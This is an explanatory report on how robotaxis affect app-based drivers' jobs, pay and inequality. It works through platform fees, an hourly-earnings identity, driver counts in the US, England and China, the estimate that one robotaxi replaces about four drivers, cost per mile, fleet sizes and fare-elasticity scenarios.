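# Robotaxis and gig drivers: how automating app-based driving changes jobs, pay and inequality

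## How app-based driving pays, and who does it

Ride-hailing is a taxi service that riders book through a phone app. The company that runs the app, called the platform, sets the fare, offers the trip to a nearby driver, collects the rider's payment and passes part of it on. Uber and Lyft run the main platforms in the United States, and DiDi leads the market in China. Most of their drivers are gig drivers, who earn by the trip, usually as independent contractors, in a car they own or lease. In a growing number of cities, they now share the market with robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, usually within a mapped service area. A gig driver's income depends on how many trips the driver gets in an hour, what riders pay, what the platform keeps and what the car costs to run, and robotaxis affect it through these same factors.

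### How a platform sets fares and pay

Fares on a ride-hailing app move with supply and demand. DiDi, in its annual report for 2025, describes two variants of its standard service, a discount version that lowers prices to attract riders in quiet hours and a faster version that lets riders pay more in busy ones. The company's software forecasts where riders and drivers will be, adjusts the incentives it offers, and recommends that drivers move from areas of low demand to areas of high demand. A matching program pairs each request with a driver, weighing distance, waiting time and the preferences of both sides. Drivers have little say over the price, but they choose when to work, where to wait and which offers to take.

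The platform keeps a share of each payment, called the fee rate. DiDi's averaged 14% in 2024, according to Lin (2025), in *Ride-Hailing Car Drivers Are China's Second-Highest Paid Blue-Collar Workers*. The share on a single trip can be well above that average. DiDi reports that in 2025 it lowered its maximum commission per order to reduce the number of high-commission trips. Drivers also receive bonuses, subsidies and, on some apps, tips. DiDi pays some compensation for driving without a passenger and for long waits. Drivers pay for fuel or electricity, insurance, repairs and wear on the car.

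New drivers must pass checks and, in many places, get a licence. DiDi verifies driving licences and vehicle registration and screens applicants' records. China also requires ride-hailing permits for both the driver and the vehicle. In England, the driver, the car and the firm that takes the bookings each need a private hire licence. For people without a suitable car, DiDi arranges leases through partner companies. Once approved, drivers have no set shifts and choose when to work by opening and closing the app. They can run two apps at once and take the better offer, since no platform guarantees hours in return for exclusivity. Drivers in Shantou, a city in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong, can choose from 19 licensed platforms, according to the city government's *汕头市出租汽车市场运行监测指标信息发布报告* (2026).

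Easy entry limits how much current drivers gain when pay rises, because more people log on and the same trips are spread over more cars. When pay falls, some drivers log off, which leaves more trips for the rest.

### The earnings identity

Four quantities determine what an hour of driving is worth:

*hourly earnings = trips per hour × fare per trip × (1 − fee rate), less vehicle costs per hour*

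Hours are time online, including waiting, and tips and bonuses are extra. This identity holds by arithmetic in any market, and it is useful for showing where a change in pay came from.

A driver who spends 60% of online time on paid trips, a share called utilisation, has 36 paid minutes in each online hour. If trips average 18 minutes, that is two trips an hour. At a fare of $15, riders pay $30 an hour, and after a 25% platform fee the driver receives $22.50. If the car costs $6 an hour to run, $16.50 remains.

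Any one of three changes would cut the driver's gross pay by 10%, to $20.25 an hour. Longer waits between requests could lower utilisation to 54% and trips to 1.8 an hour. With trips still at two an hour, the fare could fall from $15 to $13.50, or the fee rate could rise from 25% to 32.5% at the old fare. After $6 in costs, net pay would fall by nearly 14%, to $14.25, though by slightly less in the first case because a parked car burns little fuel. Hourly pay alone therefore cannot show whether there were fewer riders, lower fares or higher platform fees.

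Chinese drivers have recently faced the first two of these at once. Lin reports that the number of licensed drivers rose by 159% between 2020 and 2024 while monthly orders grew by 38%, so orders per licensed driver fell by almost half. The glut also pushed platforms to compete by cutting prices. Caixin Global's *China's ride-hailing industry feels the squeeze as market faces overload* (2025) reports that drivers' hourly earnings fell by 12.9% in 2024, to 27 yuan (a little under $4). Robotaxis can explain very little of this drop. Even in Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service, robotaxis were projected to take only 4.3% of the city's app orders by the end of 2024, according to China Policy's *social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment* (2024). Any study that blames robotaxis for a fall in pay has to separate their effect from that of an oversupply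 of drivers.

The identity also helps interpret company figures that look like good news for drivers. KrASIA's *IPO aspirant SAIC Mobility grows orders* reports that SAIC Mobility, a Chinese platform, paid drivers an average of 21.9 yuan per order in both 2024 and 2025. Orders grew by about 10% while the number of monthly active drivers fell by 9%, so the average driver completed roughly a fifth more orders and earned about a fifth more before costs. These figures don't show whether hourly pay rose. If drivers got the extra orders by staying online a fifth longer, their hourly earnings would not have changed.

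### How many people drive

Counts of app drivers vary several-fold depending on who is included. Licensed or registered drivers are allowed to work but may not be doing so. Active drivers have completed at least some work in a given month or year, and fewer still drive full-time. No country publishes counts of all three groups.

The United States has the weakest numbers. The most commonly used figure is Uber's own count of one million US drivers in 2019. The Rideshare Guy's *How Many Uber Drivers Are There?* repeats it but notes that the total has probably grown a lot since. Worldwide, Uber reported 5.4 million drivers and couriers at the end of 2022, and TaxiPoint's *Uber reaches huge EIGHT DIGIT active drivers and couriers worldwide milestone number* quotes its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a later figure of 10 million. That figure combines monthly active drivers and food couriers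 across some 70 countries, and there is no sound way to estimate the US share from it.

For a time, tax records were a better source. *Driving the Gig Economy* (2024), by Abraham, Haltiwanger and three co-authors, uses them to follow every self-employed taxi and ride-hailing driver in the country from 2010 to 2016. The study stops there partly because, from 2017, many large platforms reported drivers' receipts to the tax authority only if they exceeded $20,000 a year, and most part-time drivers receive less than that.

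Trip counts give a rough check on the number of drivers. Americans took 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips in 2024, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited in Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025). If drivers average two trips per hour online, as in the example above, those trips took 1.8 billion hours, equivalent to 900,000 people working 2,000 hours a year. The two-trip average could easily be off by a quarter in either direction. Considerably more people must have driven at some point in the year, because most drivers work part-time.

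England had 417,300 taxi and private hire driver licences on 1 April 2026, according to TaxiPoint's report of government data, up from 381,100 two years earlier, according to the Department for Transport. These totals include drivers of traditional taxis and drivers for local minicab firms. In the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2023), 67% of licences covered private hire work only, 11% taxis only and 21% both. If those shares still hold, about 367,000 people in England are licensed for private hire work, the category that covers Uber's drivers. London had 105,607 licensed private hire drivers in early May 2026, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL private hire driver numbers show signs of STABILISING* (2026). Licence counts don't show how many holders use an app, or how many drive at all.

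China's official count is the largest, and the gap between registered and active drivers is easiest to see there. The Ministry of Transport had issued 7.483 million ride-hailing driver licences by October 2024, up from 2.545 million four years earlier, according to the ministry series reproduced in CEIC's *China Ride-Hailing Service Summary*. Many of those licences are unused. Guangdong had 1.377 million licensed drivers in June 2025 but only 591,700 permitted vehicles, according to the Guangdong Department of Transport's *广东省2025年上半年度出租汽车市场运行指标信息监测报告* (2025). In the first half of 2026, Shantou had 28,389 licensed drivers and about 7,360 vehicles taking orders, or nearly four licences per working car. Two drivers sometimes share a car, but this explains only part of the gap.

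National order numbers are consistent with this. According to ministry figures in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Transportation* (2026), Chinese platforms handled 977 million orders in May 2026, or about 31.5 million a day. That is about four orders a day for each driver licence issued by late 2024, while working cars in Shantou averaged 13.6 orders a day. If Shantou's rate were typical, about 2.3 million cars could carry all the country's trips. Shantou is one mid-sized city, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

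Platforms publish their own counts of active drivers. KrASIA's *CaoCao Mobility looks to robotaxis for growth* (2026) reports that CaoCao averaged 758,000 monthly active drivers in the first half of 2026, up 36.8% from a year earlier. DiDi's count of 35 million active drivers and delivery partners covers 15 countries and includes anyone who worked even briefly during 2025. Adding such counts together would include many people more than once, because drivers who use several apps are counted by each one.

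### Hours, and what contractor status leaves out

Most people who work through Uber do so part-time. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), a policy paper on robotaxis, states that 61% of the company's drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week and 85% for fewer than 40. If the three groups average 10, 30 and 50 hours, the 15% who work full-time supply over a third of all hours, while the 61% who work least supply less than 30%. Statistics about the typical hour of driving therefore reflect full-timers more than statistics about the typical driver do.

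Uber's percentages include food couriers. They also count only time on Uber, so someone who splits a 45-hour week between Uber and Lyft can appear as a part-timer on both. American data from Gridwise, a firm that collects earnings records from drivers, are in the same range. Axios cites Gridwise averages for early 2025 of about $23 an hour on either app and weekly earnings of $513 on Uber and $318 on Lyft, which works out to roughly 22 hours a week on Uber and 14 on Lyft. The $23 appears to be pay before the cost of the car.

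In China driving is much closer to a full-time job. A survey of more than 5,400 drivers in 13 provincial-level regions, summarised by Lin, found that they worked an average of 6.4 hours a day, though most worked around ten. More than half were their family's main or only earner, and 77% had started driving after losing a job. They made an average of 7,623 yuan a month. At Caixin's figure of 27 yuan an hour, earning that much would take about 280 hours, or more than nine hours every day of the month. That is much closer to the ten hours most drivers worked than to the 6.4-hour average, though the two sources may define earnings differently.

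Researchers have documented reasonably well why people in the United States accept these terms. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 601 Uber drivers in which 91% said they drove to earn extra income, 87% to be their own boss and set their schedule, and 74% to steady an unpredictable income. Many drivers stayed only a short time. In the tax records, new entrants were increasingly likely to combine driving with a wage from another job, and people who had lost jobs found app driving a much more attractive fallback than taxi driving had been.

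The contractor status that allows this freedom also removes most of an employee's protections. American platform workers typically lack employer-provided benefits and the protections of employment law, including the federal minimum wage and overtime pay. They also generally fall outside state unemployment insurance, so a driver who stops getting trips, and has not legally lost a job, cannot claim benefits as a warehouse worker could if their site closed. Some places have made exceptions. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", an intermediate status that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

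Contractor status also keeps drivers out of the statistics that economists normally use to detect job losses. Abraham and colleagues use unemployment insurance records to identify displaced workers, whom they define as employees who left a workplace in a year when its staff shrank sharply. Gig drivers have no workplace and no such records, so robotaxis could halve the work in a city without adding anyone to this kind of count. Drivers would instead work shorter hours, earn less per hour, or stop using the apps.

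### Two ways a robotaxi reaches the rider

In Austin, a rider who orders a car on Uber may get a robotaxi or a human driver. In this hybrid network, the platform decides which to offer each request to first. Uber runs the same arrangement in Atlanta and Phoenix. In China, DiDi opened a fully driverless service in Guangzhou in 2025, and *Didi, T3 Go, and CaoCao Mobility Race to Scale China Robotaxi Services* (Lu, 2026) describes several ride-hailing platforms expanding their robotaxi services.

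Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides in San Francisco through its own app, which has no human drivers. It competes there with Uber and Lyft for riders, and each trip it wins is one they can't offer to their drivers. In Phoenix, Waymo takes bookings through both its own app and Uber's.

Uber argues that hybrid networks are easier on drivers than robotaxi-only services. A robotaxi-only operator needs enough cars to meet demand in its busiest hour, which pushes it to build a large fleet quickly, whereas a hybrid platform can add robotaxis gradually and use human drivers for the peaks. The reasoning is sound, but it also serves Uber's interests, because the company earns its fee only on trips booked through its app. Nor does it guarantee that a hybrid platform will keep offering drivers the better trips. As evidence, Uber says that driver pay has held steady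 in its hybrid cities and slipped in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Both kinds of network add robotaxis, which can stay on the road on slow nights after many human drivers have gone home. Drivers weigh what they expect to earn against what else they could do with the time, and many log off when demand drops. A robotaxi has no such alternative, so, as Uber's paper points out, its owner gains by keeping it on the road as long as fares cover the running costs, and those costs are likely to fall.

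### Displacement, market growth and new tasks

Automation affects drivers' work in three ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for human drivers when robotaxis take trips that people would have driven. The market-growth effect is the rise in total trips when rides become cheaper, quicker or more attractive. New tasks are jobs that robotaxis create, such as cleaning and charging the cars or helping them remotely when they get stuck.

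Suppose human drivers in a city serve 100,000 app trips a day. Robotaxis arrive and carry 20,000 trips a day, and the total rises to 110,000 because some riders like them or find the wait shorter. Human drivers are left with 90,000 trips. They would have kept all 100,000 only if the total had grown by 20,000, the number of trips the robotaxis carried.

The effect of the missing 10,000 trips on pay depends on how many drivers stay. If they all stay online for the same hours, each gets 10% fewer trips, and the hourly pay of the driver in the earlier example falls from $16.50 to $14.25. If total hours fall by a tenth because some people drive less or quit, the remaining drivers get two trips an hour again and their pay recovers, while the loss falls on those who left. Cheap robotaxis may also push down fares for everybody, which would reduce the second term of the identity even on the trips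 that drivers keep.

Ride-hailing once competed with taxis much as robotaxis may compete with ride-hailing drivers. Abraham and colleagues found that after Uber entered a city, low-earning taxi drivers left the trade at a higher rate, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities with no limit on the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities. The researchers had expected that extra demand from the new apps might offset some of the harm, so the precedent leaves open whether robotaxis would reduce drivers' earnings. One large difference from robotaxis is that every Uber added in 2014 had a paid driver.

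The earnings identity does not include new tasks, because the work is paid by the hour or by salary and may go to other people. Uber lists fleet management, maintenance, remote operations and oversight as examples, but concedes that these positions are "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". A depot job with fixed shifts is also a poor fit for someone who drives ten hours a week around other work.

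## How much human driving a robotaxi replaces

Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, because most drivers work part-time and a robotaxi is online for most of the day. The estimate supports Uber's case against robotaxi-only networks, so Uber has a reason to prefer a high number. But public data on Waymo's California service give almost the same figure. They also show how much the figure depends on the hours a "driver" works.

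### Rebuilding the four-driver figure

The simplest method is to compare the trips a robotaxi completes in a week with the trips a person completes:

*drivers replaced = robotaxi trips per week ÷ (driver's trips per online hour × driver's online hours per week)*

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the start of that month, it had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg's counts, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Dividing the weekly rides by 2,100 cars gives 170 rides per car per week, or about 24 a day.

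The human driver in the earlier example completes two trips per online hour, so matching the robotaxi's 170 weekly trips would take 85 hours a week. Very few people drive that much. Under the earlier assumptions about weekly hours, Uber's drivers and couriers average about 21 hours, so 85 hours equals the work of 4.1 average drivers.

The robotaxi itself is on the road for more than 85 hours a week. Waymo's California cars covered 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, or about 170 miles per car per day. At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, that means 11 to 12 hours a day in motion, plus time parked between trips. A car available for 20 hours a day would make only 1.2 trips an hour, fewer than the human driver. It would replace fewer than the seven drivers you get by dividing its 140 available hours a week by a 20-hour driving week, because its extra hours include the middle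 of the night, when few people want a ride.

The result depends heavily on drivers' weekly hours and less on their trips per hour. This table assumes the robotaxi always gives 170 rides a week.

| Driver's trips per online hour | Driver hours replaced per week | Drivers replaced, at 10 hours a week each | At 20 hours | At 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 113 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 85 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
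| 2.5 | 68 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The fleet count is the least reliable input. Bloomberg's numbers are minimums and leave out a few dozen cars in San Diego. If the state had 2,500 cars, each would complete about 143 rides a week and replace 3.4 average drivers. Uber's "about four" is therefore a reasonable estimate for California in 2026, give or take one driver.

This replacement rate does not apply where people drive longer hours. Working cars in Shantou average 13.6 orders a day, so a robotaxi that completed 24 would replace fewer than two of them.

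### Headcount, full-time jobs and a fleet of 1,000

A robotaxi that replaces 85 hours of human driving a week replaces 2.1 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, even if four drivers shared those hours. Full-time equivalents are the better measure of how much paid work disappears, while headcount better measures how many people notice. A campaigner can make the same loss look four times larger by counting drivers who work ten hours a week instead of full-timers.

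Suppose a single city gets 1,000 robotaxis. A first estimate of the human hours they displace needs these assumptions:

- Each robotaxi completes 170 rides a week, the California average. This already allows for cars that are charging or under repair.
- Human drivers complete two trips per online hour, and their trips are about as long as the robotaxis' trips.
- Every robotaxi ride replaces a trip that a gig driver would have made.
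- The drivers who remain are as busy as before, so total hours fall in line with trips.

The fleet then carries 170,000 rides and displaces 85,000 driver hours a week. That is 2,125 full-time-equivalent jobs, or about 4,250 people driving 20 hours a week.

The third assumption is the least realistic, because some robotaxi riders would otherwise have taken a bus or a taxi, walked, or stayed at home. If only half of the rides would otherwise have gone to gig drivers, as in the earlier example of a growing market, the loss falls to 42,500 hours, or about 1,060 full-time-equivalent jobs. California's regulator counts robotaxi rides but not the trips they replaced, so its data don't show the actual share.

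The same loss of hours could mean that 4,250 people stop driving, or that 42,500 people each lose two hours of work a week and nobody quits. A survey that counted active drivers would detect only the first outcome.

### What limits replacement

The four-driver figure is a weekly average and doesn't hold at the busiest hours. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, a robotaxi carries one party at a time, just as a human driver does, so a fleet of 1,000 can replace only about 1,000 drivers. If more than about a quarter of the 4,250 displaced drivers usually worked at that hour, the city would be short of cars. A robotaxi-only fleet large enough for that peak would sit partly idle at other times, so each car would make fewer trips and replace fewer drivers.

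Miles driven without a rider also reduce how much human driving a robotaxi replaces. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second, according to Hubbard. Waymo drove 18% more miles but completed 3% fewer rides, so each mile replaced roughly 18% less human work than in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests several possible causes, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars preparing for new territory. If the fleet did outgrow demand, the next 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco would replace fewer drivers than the last 1,000 did.

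Service areas set a harder limit, because a trip that starts or ends outside the boundary still needs a human driver. At the start of September, Waymo covered more than 330 square miles around San Francisco and 350 in Phoenix, but only 50 in Dallas, Houston and San Diego. The areas are growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within one week in October. But Uber considers about 8,000 of the US cities it serves unlikely to be workable for robotaxis in the foreseeable future. Uber benefits from that view, since those cities would stay on its app, but it is also hard to keep an expensive car busy in small towns with few trips per square mile.

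Regulators can reduce as well as expand the area where robotaxis may drive. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones, calling the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only to California.

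An earlier freeway pause, which ended in late July, gives some idea of how many rides Waymo loses without freeway access. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, against 315,000 in June and 357,000 in September, when freeway access had returned. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the pause, but summer demand may also have contributed. Without freeways, longer trips such as airport runs, which take more of a driver's time than the average ride, tend to go back to human drivers.

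Storms and blackouts cause shorter interruptions. Uber points out that they sometimes force robotaxis to shut down without warning, and human drivers then have to cover the whole city. Some riders also need a person to help them into the car or fold a wheelchair. These trips are a small share of the total, but a city that wants them served needs drivers who are still available after months of less work.

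Vehicle supply has been the other limit on robotaxi growth, and it is easing. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to use part of a $5 billion loan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Both reports rely on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The interim target looks ambitious, since Bloomberg's city counts put the fleet at 3,800 at the start of September, only about 200 fewer than in October.

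### Cost per mile

Removing the driver saves the largest cost of a ride but adds others. These costs have to be compared per paid mile, meaning a mile with a rider aboard, because only those miles bring in money. Waymo's California rides averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter. A human driver who makes two trips of that length per online hour covers 8.5 paid miles. The driver in the earlier example, who keeps $16.50 an hour after spending $6 on the car, therefore keeps $1.94 per paid mile and spends 71 cents on the car.

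For a robotaxi, California's totals work out at about 63,000 miles a year per car, of which about 33,000 are paid. Operators rarely publish their costs, so the robotaxi column below rests on illustrative assumptions:

- The car and its sensors cost $100,000 and last five years.
- The car uses 0.35 kilowatt-hours per mile, at 20 cents each.
- Insurance costs $8,000 a year.
- Repairs, cleaning and depot space cost $11,000 a year.
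- Each remote assistance stop costs $4 in staff time. Waymo reported 161,824 such stops in California in the quarter, about four per 100 rides.

The split of the human driver's $6 is also an assumption.

| Cost per paid mile | Human-driven car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's time | $1.94 | none |
| Vehicle | $0.24 | $0.61 |
| Fuel or electricity | $0.21 | $0.13 |
| Insurance | $0.13 | $0.24 |
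| Repairs, cleaning and depot | $0.13 | $0.33 |
| Remote assistance | none | $0.04 |
| Total | $2.65 | $1.35 |

On these numbers, a robotaxi costs about half as much to run as a human-driven car, before any platform fee. That advantage depends on the vehicle's price, how long it lasts and how busy it is. A $150,000 car that lasted only three years would raise the robotaxi's total to about $2.26. If the original car carried riders for about half as many miles a year, its cost per paid mile would roughly equal the human driver's. Operators therefore have a strong reason to reduce empty miles. Raising the share of miles with a rider from 52% back to 58%, the level Waymo had reached earlier, would cut the cost per paid mile by about a tenth.

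The table also leaves out software development, mapping and the expense of opening new cities, which are very large costs at present. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. That figure cannot be converted into a cost per mile, because the accounts do not separate Waymo from the other businesses or research from operations. It does show that a low running cost per car can coexist with very large losses. Uber expects lower operating costs to make rides cheaper over time but concedes that this has not happened yet.

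In China, a driver's time costs only about 45 cents per paid mile, assuming the same trip pattern and the 27 yuan an hour that Caixin reported for 2024. A $100,000 robotaxi could not compete with that, so Chinese operators need much cheaper vehicles. Baidu has priced its RT6 robotaxi at 204,600 yuan, less than $30,000, which lowers the vehicle cost in the table from 61 cents to 18.

### Fleets and rides in late 2026

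Waymo is by far the largest US operator. Its California data don't include a national ride total, but the state had about 55% of Waymo's cars in September and about the same share of its miles in the second quarter. If California also had 55% of the rides, Waymo provided roughly 650,000 rides a week nationwide in September. Cars in newer cities were probably less busy than those in San Francisco, which would make this estimate too high.

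Tesla's fleet is harder to judge because the available count is of registered cars, which may not be carrying passengers. The Texas register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas in mid-November 2026, against 1,321 Waymos, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat model without a steering wheel, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Waymo has a similar gap, since Bloomberg's September counts for its four Texas cities total only about 500 cars, although some of the difference reflects growth in the autumn.

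Miles driven are a better guide to how much human driving robotaxis replace. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor in their best week up to October, while Waymo's averaged 3.9 million a week between April and June, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). In Austin, Tesla drove 438,000 miles in one week, more than Waymo's spring average of 406,000, but the figures come from different months. Tesla had about 1,300 driverless cars registered in Texas in early November, so they would have averaged about 430 miles each in its best week. Waymo's California cars averaged about 1,200 miles a week. At those rates, a registered Tesla replaces perhaps a third as much human driving as a working Waymo.

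Tesla has since said its robotaxis have passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving. In early December, Cybercabs were carrying riders only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on the 10th.

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, and its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That is about 1.6 million miles a week, or two-fifths of Waymo's second-quarter average, and it may include test driving. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter, and the fleet in Dubai doubled, but these growth rates are hard to interpret without the starting numbers. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for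 the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week.

The figures for the smaller operators are older. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide each passed 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025, and Pony.ai aimed for more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. Amazon's Zoox, which builds a vehicle without a steering wheel, began offering free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a few dozen vehicles. All three planned to expand, so their current fleets are probably larger.

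### Forecasts of spread

S&P Global expects robotaxis to carry 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and to reach parity with human drivers about 2041. Waymo's estimated 650,000 rides a week come to about 34 million a year, or just under 1% of the 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips Americans took in 2024. Reaching 10% by the end of 2030 would require that share to grow by about 80% a year. Going from 10% to half of all trips by 2041 would then require only about 16% a year, which would fit a fast spread through the easy cities and a slow one through the rest.

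The number of cars this implies is plausible. If the market stayed at 3.6 billion trips, 10% of it would be 360 million rides a year, which about 41,000 robotaxis could carry at California's 170 rides a week. If the market grew by 5% a year from 2024, the same share would take about 55,000. Goldman Sachs reached a similar result by a different method in 2025, forecasting about 35,000 US robotaxis in 2030 with some 8% of the ride-hailing market.

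Waymo's plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would supply nearly half of the 41,000 cars three years early. At the California rate of rides per car, they would provide 3.4 million rides a week, or about 5% of the 2024 market. S&P's 2030 figure looks cautious if Waymo hits its target and finds riders for the cars, but finding the riders is less certain than hitting the target. Waymo's California rides in September were up 50% on a year earlier, well short of the 80% annual growth needed to meet the forecast, so most of the remaining growth would have to come from new cities and from Tesla.

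Tesla's factory plans would allow for many more robotaxis. The company intends to end Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab, and to build a plant near Berlin that could produce up to a million Cybercabs a year after it opens in 2029, IT之家 reports. One year's output at that rate would be many times the number of cars needed for 10% of US trips. But factory capacity is a poor predictor of rides, as the gap between Tesla's registrations and its miles already shows. The cars would also need permits, service areas and enough riders.

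### Earlier forecasts of lost driving jobs

Economists and campaigners predicted large losses of driving work before any company had opened a driverless taxi service to the public. In 2017 Goldman Sachs estimated that self-driving vehicles could eliminate 300,000 US driving jobs a year at the peak of adoption. The Center for Global Policy Solutions, a Washington think tank, warned the same year that a rapid transition could eliminate more than four million jobs. Both estimates included truck and delivery drivers, who far outnumber taxi drivers.

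Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, modelled slower change. They simulated several paths of adoption, based on how earlier technologies spread, and found that self-driving vehicles would eliminate between 1.3 and 2.3 million jobs over 30 years. The effect on unemployment would peak between 2045 and 2050, when it would raise the rate by 0.06 to 0.13 percentage points. The increase is small because the losses are spread over decades, during which many drivers would retire or change jobs anyway.

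Eight years later, the losses are a small fraction of any of these figures. If all 4,000 Waymos were as busy as those in California, and every ride replaced a gig driver's trip, they would displace 340,000 driver hours a week, or 8,500 full-time-equivalent jobs. Tesla's best week would add about a tenth. The total is less than 1% of the lower figure in the 2018 study, and about 1% of the 900,000 full-time-equivalent jobs that US ride-hailing supports by the rough estimate given earlier.

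That comparison is stronger evidence against forecasts of a rapid transition than against the forecast by Groshen and colleagues, which put the heaviest job losses in the 2040s. By the same calculation, 20,000 Waymos at the end of 2027 would replace driving equivalent to 42,500 full-time jobs, a fivefold rise in little over a year.

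## Work that robotaxis add: more rides and new support jobs

More rides and new support jobs could both offset part of the driving work that robotaxis take. The growth in rides is uncertain and could be large, but the number of support jobs is small on any plausible assumptions.

### How far fares would have to fall

Economists measure riders' response to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in trips when fares change by one per cent. The number is negative, because trips fall as fares rise, but it is simpler to drop the minus sign. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fare cut brings about 2% more trips. For larger cuts, a common approximation holds the elasticity, *e*, constant:

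*new trips ÷ old trips = (old fare ÷ new fare)^e*

If fares halve, trips rise by 41% at an elasticity of 0.5, double at 1 and quadruple at 2.

Human drivers keep all their trips only if the market grows enough to make room for the robotaxis. If robotaxis end up with a share *s* of all trips, the total has to reach 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level. Putting this into the formula gives the fare at which drivers' trips hold steady:

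*new fare = old fare × (1 − s)^(1/e)*

| Robotaxis' share of all trips | Growth in total trips needed | Fare cut needed at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 15% | 18% | 28% | 15% | 8% |
| 30% | 43% | 51% | 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 29% |

The 15% row is close to conditions in Waymo's main markets. The data firm YipitData estimates that robotaxis account for 15% of the value of ride orders in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Their share of trips is probably a little lower, perhaps 13%, because a Waymo ride costs more than an Uber or Lyft.

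The table refers to the average fare across all rides, including those with human drivers. If only robotaxis get cheaper, their fares must fall much further to lower that average by the same amount. At an elasticity of 1 and a 15% share, robotaxi rides would have to be free. At an elasticity of 2, they would have to cost 52% less than before, slightly more than the whole saving in the earlier estimate of running costs.

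If human-driven fares fall too, drivers keep their trips but earn less on each one. With a 15% robotaxi share and an elasticity of 1, riders spend the same total as before and robotaxis take 15% of it, so drivers' combined fares drop by 15%. At an elasticity of 1 or below, no across-the-board fare cut can prevent drivers' combined fares from falling. At an elasticity of 2, a 15% cut would keep their combined fares level, but they would have to complete 18% more trips. Their hourly earnings would still fall unless they spent much less time waiting between trips.

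### What robotaxi rides cost now

Most robotaxi rides still cost more than human-driven ones. Much of the public data comes from Obi (2026), whose app compares prices across ride-hailing companies. Obi collected fares in the San Francisco area in spring 2025 and again from late November 2025 to 1 January 2026. CleanTechnica reports the spring averages, and Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports the winter ones.

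| Average fare, San Francisco area | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −4% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% |
| Tesla, with a safety monitor | not yet operating | $8.17 | |

Waymo's premium over Uber shrank from 31% to 13%. Uber's higher fares accounted for nearly three-quarters of the change, and Waymo's lower fares for the rest. The winter sample covered the holidays and included the South Bay, so part of the increase in Uber and Lyft fares may be unrelated to robotaxis. Still, the two largest human-driven services became more expensive, while the market-growth argument depends on cheaper rides.

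Tesla is the exception, with an average fare less than half of Uber's and no surge pricing. But it had only about 156 cars in the area, against roughly 1,000 Waymos, and its riders waited longer. It was also still paying someone to ride in each car. Axios considers the fares likely to be subsidised, as Uber's and Lyft's were in their early years, so they are weak evidence of what rides will cost later. Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026) reported in August that Zoox rides could cost more than an Uber.

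These averages also leave out wide differences between customers. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft routinely charge people significantly different prices for the same ride, based on checks by 174 volunteers on dozens of routes in 18 states in spring 2026. Obi's winter fares are also nearly a year old.

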